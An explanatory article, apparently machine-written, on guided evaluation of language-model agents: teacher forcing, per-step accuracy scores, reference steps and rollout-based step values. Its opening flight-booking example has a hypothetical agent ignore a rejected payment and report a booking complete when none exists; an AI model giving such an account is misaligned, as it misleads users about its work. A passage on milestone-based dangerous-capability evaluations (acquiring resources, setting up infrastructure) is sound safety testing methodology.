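# Testing language model agents one step at a time with correct earlier steps supplied

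## What a guided evaluation measures

A guided evaluation tests an AI agent one decision at a time. Before each decision, the tester replaces the agent's earlier steps with correct ones, then asks for the next step and scores only that step. More commonly, testers let an agent work through a whole task and check whether it reached the goal. Most users care about that result, but it is a poor measure of the agent's individual decisions. An agent that makes an early mistake has to build on it for the rest of the task, and the final result doesn't show whether a failed attempt involved one bad decision or many.

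An agent here is a language model together with the software that lets it act on an environment, for example by running commands, filling in forms or querying a database. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that testing an agent means testing the model and that software together. A step is one decision by the agent, followed by the environment's response. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a collection of computer-security exercises, splits each step into three parts. First, the agent produces an action from what it has in memory. The test software then executes the action, which changes the environment and yields an observation. Finally, the agent adds its response and the observation to its memory.

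The trajectory is the whole sequence of steps and responses in one attempt. The history is the earlier steps and responses included in the model's context, which is the text it receives before it decides. The Cybench agent, for instance, kept only the task prompt and the last three rounds, so on a long task its history covered a small part of its trajectory. The state is the actual condition of the environment at a given step, regardless of what the history contains. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends its work by announcing that it has booked a flight. The flight is booked only if the airline's database contains a reservation.

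### One booking, tested two ways

Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest direct flight from Manchester to Lisbon on 12 June, add one checked bag, and pay with a voucher that covers flights up to 30 June. The job takes four steps: search for flights on that date, choose one, add the bag, and pay.

The agent types 12 July. The site returns July flights, and the agent competently picks the cheapest direct one and adds the bag. The payment page rejects the voucher because the flight is too late. The agent overlooks the error message and reports that the booking is complete, but no reservation exists, and one for July would have been useless.

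This was a free-running evaluation, in which each step builds on the agent's own earlier steps. The tester recorded a failure, but nobody could tell from that result alone whether the agent can pay with a voucher, because it never reached a payment page where the voucher was valid.

In a guided evaluation of the same booking, the agent again types 12 July. The tester marks the step wrong and replaces the date with 12 June. The tester must also change the history to show a search for 12 June and the state to match, so that the site displays the June flights. The agent then chooses the cheapest direct flight on that page, adds the bag, and successfully pays with the voucher, so it has made one mistake in four decisions.

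The teacher is whatever supplies the correct steps. It may be an algorithm, a recording of a person doing the task, an expert on hand, or another model. The reference step is the step the teacher takes at a given point. When the agent's step matches the reference step, the tester replaces nothing, so guided and unguided tests are identical until the agent first takes a different step.

### Three scores for the same agent

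Guided accuracy is the share of steps the model gets right when all earlier steps come from the teacher. Own-path accuracy is the share of steps that are right given the state the agent itself has reached. Task success is the share of free-running attempts that reach the goal. These three measures have different values in the booking example.

| Step | Free-running: right from where the agent stands? | Guided: right after correct earlier steps? |
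|---|---|---|
| Search for the date | No, enters 12 July | No, enters 12 July |
| Choose the flight | Yes, cheapest direct flight in July | Yes, cheapest direct flight in June |
| Add the bag | Yes | Yes |
| Pay with the voucher | No, overlooks the rejection | Yes |
| Score | Own-path accuracy 2/4 | Guided accuracy 3/4 |

Task success is 0 out of 1. Over many attempts the scores become averages, and for a task of *T* steps one can write the two accuracies as

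guided accuracy = (1/*T*) Σ Pr(step *t* is right | the teacher's steps 1 to *t* − 1)

own-path accuracy = (1/*T*) Σ Pr(step *t* is right | the agent's own steps 1 to *t* − 1)

with the sum running over *t* from 1 to *T*. (A free-running agent may take more or fewer steps than the teacher, in which case its own number of steps replaces *T* in the second line.) The agent is the same in both. The difference lies in where it stands when it has to decide.

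In the booking, the agent's own path was harder than the teacher's because the July date created a problem with the voucher that the June date did not. A history of mistakes may also by itself make further mistakes more likely, an effect that Sinha, Arun and colleagues call self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). But a mistake can also make later steps easier. If the July page had listed a single direct flight and the June page forty, choosing correctly would have been easier in July, and own-path accuracy could have been higher than guided accuracy.

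Task success can also be higher than either accuracy would suggest. If the agent notices the July dates on the results page, goes back, and searches again, it can reach the goal despite its mistake. This can't happen in a guided test, because the teacher corrects the date before the agent can notice it. Guided accuracy therefore doesn't measure how well an agent recovers from its own errors, which may matter a good deal in long tasks.

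Own-path accuracy depends on what counts as a right step. In the table, picking the cheapest July flight counts as right, but one could reasonably say that the only right move on a page of July flights is to go back, which would lower own-path accuracy from 2/4 to 0/4. Sinha and colleagues use the lenient reading for what they call step accuracy, counting a step as right if it updates the state correctly, whether or not the state was correct beforehand. Their test asks a model to keep a running total of numbers that it looks up, so a model whose total is already wrong still gets credit for adding the right number to it. This reading seems natural for sums but less obviously so for bookings, and a tester who reports own-path accuracy needs to state which reading applies. Sinha and colleagues' task accuracy is stricter than task success as defined here, because it requires an attempt with no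 mistakes, while task success also counts attempts in which the agent repaired a mistake.

### Teacher forcing and exposure bias

Supplying correct earlier steps is a much older practice than language model agents. It began as a way to train recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a summary of the past. When such a network produces a sequence, each output becomes part of the input for the next. Early in training most of these outputs are wrong, so the network would mostly learn to continue from errors. Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*, named the remedy teacher forcing. Wherever a correct value exists, it replaces the network's own output in all later computation. In the passage quoted in Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?*,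 they describe the technique as already in frequent use. It is like marking an exam question in several parts, where the teacher scores part (a) and then gives the student the right answer to use in part (b).

A recurrent network trained with the correct previous item as input must work from its own guesses once training is over. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) worried that an early mistake would then lead the network into situations it had never met in training, where further mistakes were likely. They proposed choosing at random, at each item, whether to give the network the true previous item or its own guess, and using its own guesses more often as training goes on.

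In one experiment, they trained networks to label short slices of recorded speech and measured each network's error rate twice, once with the true earlier labels supplied and once with the network relying on its own. The network that had always received true earlier labels in training, a method called teacher forcing, got 15.0% of slices wrong with the true labels supplied and 46.0% wrong on its own. A network that had always worked from its own earlier labels in training got 34.6% and 35.8% wrong. Of the five training schemes compared, teacher forcing had the lowest error rate when true labels were supplied and the highest when the networks ran on their own.

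The two measurements used different sets of recordings, and the free-running one also searched over ten candidate sequences at a time, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But the second network's error rate differed by only 1.2 points between them, so the recordings are unlikely to explain a gap of 31 points. Bengio and colleagues suspect that the labels are responsible. Neighbouring slices of speech usually carry the same label, so a network can do very well by relying on the previous label and making little use of the sound, as long as the previous label is correct. If they are right, this reliance improved the guided score but hurt the network once correct labels were no longer supplied.

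Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the term exposure bias for the problem that a model is trained only on real data and never on its own predictions. They also found a weakness in the coin-flip remedy, which feeds the network its own words but still uses the original sentence as the answer key. Suppose the original sentence is "I took a long walk" and the network has so far written "I took a walk". The fifth word of the original is "walk", so training pushes the network to write "walk" again. Similarly, a tester who lets an agent run freely and then compares its fifth step with the teacher's may penalise a sensible move, because the two are no longer in the same situation.

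A guided evaluation keeps the agent on the teacher's path during the test by supplying the correct earlier steps. *AQA-Bench* (Yang, Zhao and Xie, 2024) did this with chat models that had to follow a search algorithm. Guiding an agent usually takes more work than guiding a text generator. A text generator's only environment is the text so far, so replacing a word is enough to correct it. For an agent using a booking site, the site also has to be on the correct page.

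### What testers want to know

People turn to guided tests with three rather different questions, and the design that suits one may not suit another.

A guided evaluation tests whether a model can make a single decision in a task, such as paying with a voucher. The tester supplies the correct earlier steps so that the agent faces the decision under fair conditions. The result therefore shows only whether the model can make the decision when everything before it is in order.

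A guided evaluation can show where in a task an agent fails because it scores every step. Free-running attempts are an inefficient way to collect these scores. If the agent enters the wrong date in eight bookings out of ten, ten free-running attempts give at most two observations of how it handles payment after a correct date, while ten guided attempts give ten.

A guided evaluation measures the final result an agent reaches when some of the work is done for it, either by a teacher who supplies certain steps or by an expert who steps in when it gets stuck. Zhang and colleagues built a mild form of this help into Cybench because many of its tasks were too hard for the agents of the time. Without guidance, the best agents of 2024 solved only tasks that the fastest human team had finished within 11 minutes, while the hardest task in the set had taken nearly 25 hours. Agents have since passed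 that limit. In the guided version, each task comes with a series of smaller questions that lead up to the final one. The final question is the same as in the unguided version, so the two results can be compared. In one run, GPT-4o failed to name the file that contained a weakness. The next question included the file's name, and the agent then answered the remaining questions and solved the task.

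Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have a particular reason to test agents with help. They want to know how close an agent is to, say, acquiring resources or setting up its own infrastructure, but Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) observe in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that complete successes at such tasks are rare. Evaluators therefore learn very little from a few dozen failures in a row. Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent has an independent one in ten chance of passing each. It will complete the whole task about once in ten thousand runs, and forty full runs have a 0.4% chance of including even one success. If the evaluator instead prepares the environment as it should be at the start of each milestone and gives the agent ten attempts at each, the chance that it passes at least one milestone is above 98%. This milestone method, which Yanambaka Venkata and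 colleagues credit to Phuong and colleagues (2024), is guided evaluation in larger steps. The teacher supplies everything up to a milestone, and the agent has to complete the next stretch by itself. Partial ability may be dangerous in itself if a human user can do the part that the agent cannot.

Even when all forty attempts fail, the conclusion depends on how much progress the agent loses after a failure outside the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate from such a record how many attempts at single milestones an agent could make while its chance of completing the whole task stays at or below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. Under their assumptions, the answer is 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, and only 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures also assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed from the states it reaches by itself than from the prepared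 ones, which the milestone attempts do not test.

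## Running the test: the teacher-guiding procedure and its per-step score

AQA-Bench, a collection of search puzzles by Yang and colleagues, shows the whole procedure in a simple setting, because an algorithm can work out each correct next step. In the first of its three basic environments, the test program picks a number from a known range and, after each of the model's guesses, reports whether the number is higher or lower. The teacher is binary search, which always guesses the middle of the remaining range, halving it each time.

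The other two environments use a graph, which is a set of numbered nodes with edges between some of them. The model has to visit every node in as few rounds as possible, but it learns a node's neighbours only by visiting that node. Depth-first search moves from the current node to an unvisited neighbour, and goes back the way it came when none are left. Breadth-first search visits all the neighbours of the starting node, then the neighbours of those, and so on, which requires a queue of nodes still to visit.

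Each environment also has a story version with the same rules. In one, an old witch offers a chest of gold to a visitor who can guess how many coins it holds. In another, an explorer has to visit every cave in an underground system. The plain graph puzzles name the algorithm and describe how it works, but the cave stories leave this out, so a model loses marks there for departing from an algorithm it wasn't told to use.

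### The loop

For each test case, the tester repeats five actions:

1. Show the model the instructions and the history, which contains the teacher's earlier steps and the environment's responses to them.
2. Take the model's answer.
3. Compare it with the reference step and record whether it was right.
4. Put the reference step into the history in place of the model's answer.
5. Carry out the reference step in the environment, add the response to the history, and start again, until the teacher has finished the task.

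Suppose the range is 1 to 15 and the number is 6. The model guesses 8, which is also the teacher's guess, and the response is "lower". The model then guesses 7. Binary search would have guessed 4, the middle of 1 to 7, so the tester marks the step wrong and writes 4 into the history. The tester also changes the response from "lower", which is correct for 7, to "bigger", which is correct for 4. If the old response stayed in place, the history would put the number below 4 and no later guess could be right. With the correct response, the remaining possibilities are 5, 6 and 7. The model guesses 6, and the case ends with two right steps out of three.

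A tester also has to decide whether the wrong guess stays visible. If the history contains both the 7 and the 4 that replaced it, the model has seen a correction and can learn from it, and different models will face different histories. An illustration in the AQA-Bench paper shows the model's answer and the teacher's together, but the prompts in its appendix contain only the opening instructions, so it is unclear what a model sees after an error. *TRACER* (2026), which tests methods for choosing the software tools to offer an agent at each step, is more explicit. It records the agent's selection but passes on the correct call instead, so a wrong selection cannot affect the next step. This design measures guided accuracy more cleanly. Anyone who leaves the error visible should report it, since the score then partly measures how well the model uses corrections.

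Removing the errors also makes the test easier to run. No history depends on what the model did, so the tester can prepare all the histories in advance and ask for the steps in any order, or all at once. *Where to Look* (2026), a study of models that explore a scene to reach a given viewpoint, measured per-step accuracy this way with 500 prepared prompts and eight answers to each. The tester may not need a working environment either. In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026), which tests agents that operate phone apps, the model follows a recorded trajectory and typically sees a static screenshot at each step. The recording is enough because a guided test needs only the phone's responses to the reference steps, which the recording already contains.

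Replacing a step is easy in AQA-Bench because the model must reply with only a number. Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, so replacing only the action could leave a history in which the agent argues for 7 and then guesses 4. The tester can delete the reasoning or have the teacher write a replacement, but either choice changes what the agent reads before its next decision. The phone study adapts the history to each model's limits on images and reasoning traces, so two models at the same step may receive slightly different histories.

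### The per-step score

Yang and colleagues call their score per-step accuracy, or PSACC, and compute it separately for each position in the task:

PSACC_k = N_k / N̂_k

Here *k* is the number of the step, counted from 1. N̂_k is the number of test cases in which the teacher takes at least *k* steps, and N_k is the number of those cases in which the model's answer at step *k* is right, given the teacher's first *k* − 1 steps. The overall score is the plain average over step numbers:

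PSACC_avg = (1/*K*) Σ PSACC_k

with the sum running from *k* = 1 to *K*, the largest step number in the test.

The teacher alone determines N̂_k, so a tester can calculate it before running any model. A case stays the same length even if a model solves it early or gets lost.

Suppose a test has three cases, where the range is again 1 to 15 and the numbers to find are 8, 6 and 11. Binary search finds 8 with its first guess, 6 by guessing 8, 4 and 6, and 11 by guessing 8, 12, 10 and 11. Suppose also that the model makes two mistakes, at the second step for 6 and at the fourth step for 11.

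| Step *k* | Cases that reach it (N̂_k) | Right answers (N_k) | PSACC_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

The average over step numbers is (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.625, but the model got six of its eight decisions right, which is 0.75. The two scores differ because only one case reaches the fourth step, and that single decision counts for a quarter of the average though it is only an eighth of the decisions.

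### Averaging over step numbers or pooling the steps

The figure of 0.75 is the pooled share, Σ N_k / Σ N̂_k, which equals the average of the PSACC_k values weighted by the number of cases behind each. A tester could instead average the share of correct steps in each case, which in the example gives (1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3, or about 0.81. The three methods give the same result if all cases have the same number of steps, but realistic tasks usually vary in length.

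The choice matters more when a few cases run much longer than the rest. If the test above had one case for each of the fifteen numbers, 15 cases would reach the first step, 14 the second, 12 the third and 8 the fourth, for 49 decisions in all. A single decision at the fourth step would then make up 1/32 of the average over step numbers and 1/49 of the pooled share, a modest difference. But when only a few cases reach the later steps, accuracy there is measured less precisely. If a model's true accuracy at some step is 90%, the measured value has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points when 400 cases reach that step and 9.5 points when only ten do. The average over step numbers weights both measurements equally, so a few long cases can move the overall score by chance.

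Pooling also has a weakness, because it gives more weight to decisions that come up in every case. In the number game with a fixed range, the first guess is the same decision each time. A model that always opens with 7 instead of 8 gets 15 of the 49 decisions wrong through that one habit, so its pooled score can be at most 0.69. If the score were averaged over step numbers, the maximum would be 0.75.

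For a single overall score, the pooled share is probably the better choice because it is easy to interpret as the chance that the model is right at a decision drawn at random from the test. The separate PSACC_k values are still worth publishing, each with its N̂_k, so that readers can see how many cases the later values are based on.

### Guided and free-running results

Yang and colleagues used 400 cases per basic environment in the benchmark's easier mode and reported guided scores for thirteen models from 2023 and 2024. Those models are long out of date, but the results show how much a guided score can differ from a free-running one. The free-running figure below, which they call ACC, counts only the steps a model takes before it first departs from the algorithm.

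| Model | Number guessing: guided / ACC | Depth-first: guided / ACC | Breadth-first: guided / ACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 / 0.46 | 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.88 / 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.68 / 0.01 | 0.86 / 0.61 | 0.92 / 0.52 |
| Gemini-Pro | 0.56 / 0.00 | 0.94 / 0.76 | 0.88 / 0.17 |
| Llama2-7B-chat | 0.06 / 0.00 | 0.71 / 0.24 | 0.50 / 0.00 |

It is tempting to read each gap as the benefit of having correct earlier steps, but much of it follows from the way ACC counts. Suppose a task takes *T* steps and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, whatever happened before. Its guided accuracy is *p*. The expected share of the steps that it completes before its first error is

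(*p* + *p*² + … + *p*^*T*) / *T*

which for *p* = 0.93 and *T* = 10 is about 0.69. The history makes no difference to this imaginary model, and yet its two scores are 24 points apart.

A further problem in number guessing is that a model can have a low ACC and still guess close to the target. GPT-3.5-Turbo's ACC of 0.01 means that it departed from binary search at its first guess in most cases. But Yang and colleagues also measured how far each model's closest guess was from the target, and this error was 0.00 for GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini-Pro. In the benchmark's harder mode, GPT-4-Turbo's ACC fell from 0.46 to 0.04 while the error stayed at 0.00.

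Guessing slightly off the middle of the range adds very few guesses. In the game with numbers from 1 to 15, a player who opens with 8 and continues perfectly needs 49 guesses in total across fifteen games, one for each possible number. A player who opens with 7 needs 50, but has an ACC of zero in every game because the algorithm opens with 8. In the guided test, the 7 also counts as wrong, but the player then receives the 8 and can still earn credit for later guesses.

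Own-path accuracy would be a fairer free-running counterpart to the guided score, since it too covers every step. It requires a teacher that can name the right step from any state the agent reaches, which is easy in binary search. In the earlier example with the number 6, suppose a free-running model guessed 8 and then 7, leaving the range 1 to 6. If it then guessed 3, 5 and 6, each of those guesses would be in the middle of the remaining range. Its own-path accuracy would be 4/5, against 2/3 in the guided test, while ACC would credit only the opening 8.

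*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) uses this kind of teacher. Jev is a model that picks its next action from a list of legal ones without planning in text. The test carries out whatever Jev chooses, and each environment provides a reference action for the state Jev has reached, even after mistakes. A tester with such a teacher can run the same model with and without correct earlier steps supplied, and compare the same kind of score. This would separate the effect of the earlier steps from the effect of the counting rule much better than the AQA-Bench figures can.

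The guided scores also need a baseline, because a correct step is easier to guess by chance in some tasks than in others. In number guessing, only one of many numbers is right, while a node in a graph may have just two or three neighbours, and at a dead end the only possible move is back. Llama2-7B-chat's scores of 0.71 on depth-first search and 0.06 on number guessing therefore don't mean that it was twelve times better at searching graphs.

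In a graph where node 0 has neighbours 1 and 2, and node 1 also leads to node 3, a depth-first search from 0 can visit 1, 3, 1, 0 and 2. Picking a neighbour at random is certain to be right at the first step, if either branch counts as right, and at the third, because node 3 has only one neighbour. The chance is one half at each of the other three steps, so the expected guided accuracy is 3.5/5, or 0.70. The benchmark uses different graphs and its chance level may differ, but a guided score of 0.71 on this task is weak evidence that a model can carry out the algorithm. Testers can measure the chance level by running a random chooser through the same histories and reporting its score beside the others.

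GPT-4-Turbo's ACC for depth-first search, 0.94, is slightly higher than its guided score of 0.93. If the model always gave the same answer to the same history and both scores were shares of the same steps, this couldn't happen within a single case, because the guided test credits the same opening steps as ACC and possibly some later ones. The difference may come from the averaging, since PSACC_avg gives extra weight to late steps in long cases, or it may be noise. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4-Turbo four times without guidance, and its ACC stayed between about 0.93 and 0.94 for depth-first search but varied from 0.46 to about 0.51 for number guessing. They did not report the same check for the guided scores.

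In the cave version of breadth-first search, where the instructions leave out the algorithm, GPT-3.5-Turbo's ACC fell from 0.52 to 0.10 and its guided score fell from 0.92 to 0.77. The guided score may have fallen less because the teacher's steps showed the model which algorithm to follow. But these figures can't establish how much the demonstration helped, because ACC would have fallen steeply anyway. By the formula above, a drop in per-step accuracy from 0.92 to 0.77 lowers the expected ACC of a ten-step task from 0.65 to 0.31.

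### How accuracy changes with the step number

PSACC has a value for each step number, so it can also show where in a task a model does well. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy often rose over the steps, even for the small Llama2-7B-chat, and sometimes fell again late in the task. They attribute the rise to correct steps accumulating in the history, and the later fall to the growing amount the model has to remember, such as the queue of nodes in breadth-first search.

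Both explanations are plausible, but later steps differ from earlier ones in more than the length of the history. In number guessing, the decisions get easier. With a range of 1 to 15, any of fifteen numbers could be correct at the first guess, but by the fourth only one still fits the hints. In graph search, the mix of forced moves and real choices may change as the search goes on.

The set of cases also changes from step to step. PSACC_1 covers every case, but PSACC_4 covers only those that the teacher hasn't finished in three steps. If longer cases are generally harder, the curve will fall at the end even if the model doesn't get worse at later steps. For example, a model might be right 90% of the time at every step in 100 five-step cases, and 70% of the time in 100 ten-step cases. Its curve would be flat at 80% through the fifth step and then drop to 70%. A tester can rule this out by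 drawing a separate curve for each case length.

A single PSACC curve can't separate the effect of the history from the difficulty of the decision. Doing so requires keeping the decision the same and varying only the history before it. The rise that Yang and colleagues observed is therefore a reason to suspect that correct steps help, but how much they help is still unknown.

### Guided tests of newer agents

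Testers have since applied the same procedure to other kinds of work, under names such as teacher-forced, gold-history or offline evaluation. Their scores don't show how newer models would do on the puzzles in AQA-Bench. Some of the tests also use different scoring methods.

One alternative is to group steps by kind instead of by position. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) trained small models, with 25 to 320 million parameters, to label data by clicking in a graphical program. In the guided test, the model receives the correct action history and predicts the next action. The study reports accuracy separately for button clicks and for points placed on the image, and counts how many of the points fall within 1, 3, 5 and 10 pixels of the correct place. For most agents, grouping by kind is likely to be more informative than a curve over step numbers,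 because the fourth step may be a payment in one booking and a search in another, and an average over the two has no clear meaning.

The phone study changes the denominator by computing its metrics only on steps where the model predicts an action available to both the model and the benchmark. This avoids penalising models that cannot perform every action the benchmark uses, or that propose actions it lacks. The rule seems fair, but the model's own answers then partly determine which steps count. Suppose a model faces 100 steps, proposes an unavailable action at 20 of them, and is right at 60 of the other 80. Its score is 75%, although it produced the right action at only 60% of the steps. Unlike N̂_k in AQA-Bench, the number of scored steps can differ between models, so it ought to appear beside the score.

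*Where to Look* provides an unusually direct comparison because it tested the same trained model both one step at a time and on full attempts. In the per-step test, the model matched the reference action 72.1% of the time. When it had to reach the target viewpoint by itself, over roughly 30 decisions, it succeeded in 9.4% of attempts. The paper attributes the gap to small errors that accumulate and to training that covered only the expert's states, so the model never learned to recover. Formatting mistakes can't explain the gap, at least in the per-step test, where 99.98% of the answers had a valid format. However, because the first percentage is a share of steps and the second a share of whole attempts, a large difference between them would be normal even for a model that recovers well.

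*When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in customer support. It compared four pairs of models from two families, before and after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). With correct histories supplied, fine-tuning clearly improved the models' predictions of the next action. Results for the correctness of tool calls were less consistent, varying with the metric and the model's size and family. When the models worked from their own histories, the study counted no successful workflows that required a tool, at any model size. That result may understate the models' ability, because the free-running replay used scripted customer messages and accepted only the exact reference tool calls, so it could reject an attempt that solved the problem in another way.

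## Choosing the reference steps and deciding when a step is correct

In a guided evaluation, the teacher's steps serve as both the history that the model reads and the answer key. They can work well as one and badly as the other. For example, a recording of someone booking a flight makes a good history, but it makes a poor answer key if there were other ways to book the same flight.

### Four kinds of teacher

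An exact algorithm is usually the easiest way to produce reference steps. Once someone has written the program, generating more steps takes almost no effort, and the program can often compute the right step from any state, including states that an agent reaches by mistake. Yang and colleagues could use algorithms because their puzzles have known procedures, but few of the tasks people want agents to do have one. An algorithm also picks a single step when several are equally good, so a tester who accepts only that step will mark other good steps wrong.

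Recorded human demonstrations suit almost any task that a person can do on a screen, and their main drawback is the work of collecting them. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) describes AndroidControl, a set of 15,283 demonstrations of everyday tasks in 833 phone apps. Building it took a year and 20 annotators, each of whom trained for several weeks. Testers can then reuse the recordings for any number of models.

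Recorded demonstrations contain mistakes, so someone has to check them. In *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) paid online workers to propose and demonstrate tasks on real websites, then checked all 2,411 demonstrations themselves. They discarded 61, reworded the task in 390 of the rest, and removed unnecessary steps from 187. Even a flawless recording shows only one route to the goal, so it provides no correct next step for an agent that has left that route.

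A live expert can judge a step that nobody foresaw and name the next one from any point the agent reaches, so experts suit tasks with no algorithm and no fixed route, such as repairing an unfamiliar program. But the tester must pay them again for each new model, and experts disagree. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, had at least two people judge each attempt by a web agent and a third settle conflicts.

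An expert can also supply just part of a step. In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) tested an agent called SeeAct. Its model, GPT-4V, describes the next action in words and then has to find the matching button or field on the page. When a person found the match instead, the share of correct steps rose from 39.1% to 61.9% on a sample of 30 tasks. GPT-4V evidently described the right action more often than it could find the right place on the page. However, an expert who reads a vague description generously may also supply some of the knowledge of what to do.

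A stronger model costs less than an expert and can also respond from any state, but it makes mistakes, and its way of working may not suit the model under test. Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-S1*, ran into this problem while training phone agents on recorded demonstrations. Whenever the agent departed from the recording, they put the recorded action back and tried three ways of handling the reasoning that goes with it. With 1,000 training samples and no limit on replacements, the resulting agents completed 34.5% of tasks on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in working phone apps, when the reasoning was left out, 24.0% when another model wrote it, and 32.8% when the agent wrote it after a hint. Lu and colleagues blame the 24.0% result on a mismatch in reasoning style. These results are about training, so they are only weak evidence about tests, but they give a tester some reason to keep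 a stronger model's actions and leave out its reasoning.

### Matching a single reference step

The simplest scoring rule counts a step as right only if it matches the teacher's. Suppose a graph search reaches a node with three unvisited neighbours, and the rest of the search is equally short whichever it visits first. A perfect agent that picks one at random scores 1/3 on average at this node.

Forms raise the same difficulty. If a page has three fields that can be filled in any order, an agent that fills them correctly in random order has a 1/3 chance of matching the recording at the first step. The tester then fills in the first field from the recording, so the chance is 1/2 at the second step and 1 at the third. The agent's expected guided accuracy is 11/18, or about 0.61, even though it fills in every field correctly.

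Rejecting valid alternatives lowers scores much more when a benchmark credits a task only if every step matches the reference. An agent that never makes a mistake but takes a valid alternative 20% of the time, independently at each step, would score 0.8 per step. On eight-step tasks, it would get credit for only about 17% of them (0.8^8), even though its true success rate is 100%.

The tester must also decide what counts as a match. Two people who tap the same button rarely hit the same point, so phone benchmarks allow some tolerance. *Learning with Challenges* (2026) describes a rule that accepts a tap within 14% of the screen distance from the recorded tap, or inside the same region of the image. Scrolls must go in the recorded direction. Typed text must have a similarity above 0.5 to the recorded text, based on how many characters one would have to change to make the two match.

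A rule this loose can mark real mistakes as correct. "12 July" differs from "12 June" in two of its seven characters, so its similarity is 5/7, or 0.71, and an agent that entered the wrong date in the flight booking would get credit for it. On a screen showing a list of ten rows, a tap on the row next to the right one could also pass. Single-reference scoring can therefore be too lenient as well as too strict.

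Partial credit can mislead in a similar way. Mind2Web scores the choice of element separately from the operation (click, type or select). *Ponder & Press* (2024) found that answering "click" every time gets an operation score above 80%, because most steps are clicks. The step success rate is a better measure because it requires both the element and the operation to be right.

### Accepting any optimal step

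A tester can avoid penalising equally good steps by accepting all of them. The random agent at the three-way node then scores 1. In number guessing with the range 1 to 6, guessing 3 or 4 leaves at most three possibilities, so both count as correct. If the environment is simple enough, a program can find all the correct moves by calculating how many steps would remain after each possible move and accepting every move that leaves the fewest.

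If the reference steps come from a recording, someone has to list the acceptable alternatives by hand. Deng and colleagues did some of this by accepting equivalent elements on the same page, such as two links to the same place, but this doesn't cover different routes through a website. *WebCanvas* (2024), which tests agents on live websites, checks whether the agent reaches certain intermediate states instead of comparing actions, so any route through those states earns credit. Xue and colleagues point out that such checks depend on careful annotation and can fail when a website changes.

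A tester who accepts alternative steps must also choose which step to keep in the history. If the agent visits node 2 where the algorithm would have visited node 1, the tester can keep the agent's step and have the algorithm continue from node 2. The agent's own history then stays valid, but different models face different later decisions. If the tester replaces the step with node 1, all models face the same decisions. A tester using a recording has to replace the step, because the recording doesn't include the pages that the other route would have shown.

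This rule still gives no partial credit. In number guessing, a first guess just off the middle of the range does far less harm than one at the very end, yet the rule counts both as equally wrong.

### Scoring a step by the chance of finishing

A more gradual rule asks how much a step changes the agent's chance of success. He and Li (2026), in *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, work this out for models that solve maths problems in several steps of reasoning. Let *V*(*h*) be the chance that the model ends with the right answer if it continues by itself from history *h*. Then

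value of step *k* = *V*(history up to and including step *k*) − *V*(history before step *k*)

These chances are not directly observable, so He and Li estimate them with rollouts, which are repeated attempts from the same starting point. They have the model finish the problem 128 times from just before the step and 128 times from just after it, then compare the success rates. If 60 of the first 128 attempts succeed and 80 of the second 128 do, the step's estimated value is about 0.625 − 0.469 = +0.16. The standard error of that difference is 0.06, so the estimate is still quite uncertain after 256 attempts.

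The same method can evaluate a teacher model. He and Li took 30,000 steps from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, replaced each with a step from the stronger Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and let the small model continue from there.

| Small model's original attempt | Step evaluated | Average value | Raised the chance | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | Its own | +0.032 | 51.6% | 32.6% |
| Succeeded | The stronger model's | +0.007 | 44.8% | 41.2% |
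| Failed | Its own | −0.021 | 30.2% | 43.0% |
| Failed | The stronger model's | +0.064 | 49.8% | 26.0% |

The stronger model's steps hurt the small model nearly as often as they helped in successful attempts, but helped about twice as often as they hurt in failed ones. These percentages are rough, because most of the individual values are probably small compared with the error of the estimate, and chance alone will make many harmless steps look harmful. The averages are more reliable. But the comparison between the two models' steps is somewhat uneven, because sorting attempts by outcome makes the small model's own steps look better in the successes and worse in the failures.

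He and Li's results also count against scoring a step by how likely the stronger model would have been to take it. The correlation between that likelihood and the step's value was −0.10 in successful attempts and +0.09 in failed ones. A better measure was how much the step raised the small model's own probability of the correct answer, but the correlations were still only 0.25 and 0.21.

A tester can use step values to find the steps that did the most harm, but can't simply replace guided accuracy with an agent's average step value. A perfect agent's steps all have a value of zero, because its chance of success is 1 before and after each one. More generally, if the agent that takes the step also does the rollouts, the values of the steps it might take at any point average out to zero, because its chance of success before the step is the average of its chances afterwards. To rank agents, the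 tester could have one fixed agent complete the task from wherever each candidate's step leads, and count a step as right if it doesn't noticeably lower that fixed agent's chance of success.

Whether to use rollouts will usually depend on how much work they take. Scoring every step of one eight-step attempt takes 8 × 128 = 1,024 rollouts, as the result after the last step is already known. A rollout in maths needs only text, but on a booking site the tester would have to restore the site to the same state a thousand times and make sure that no payments were real. Rollouts therefore make most sense in simulated environments, or for the few steps whose correctness people dispute.

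### Recorded demonstrations on the web

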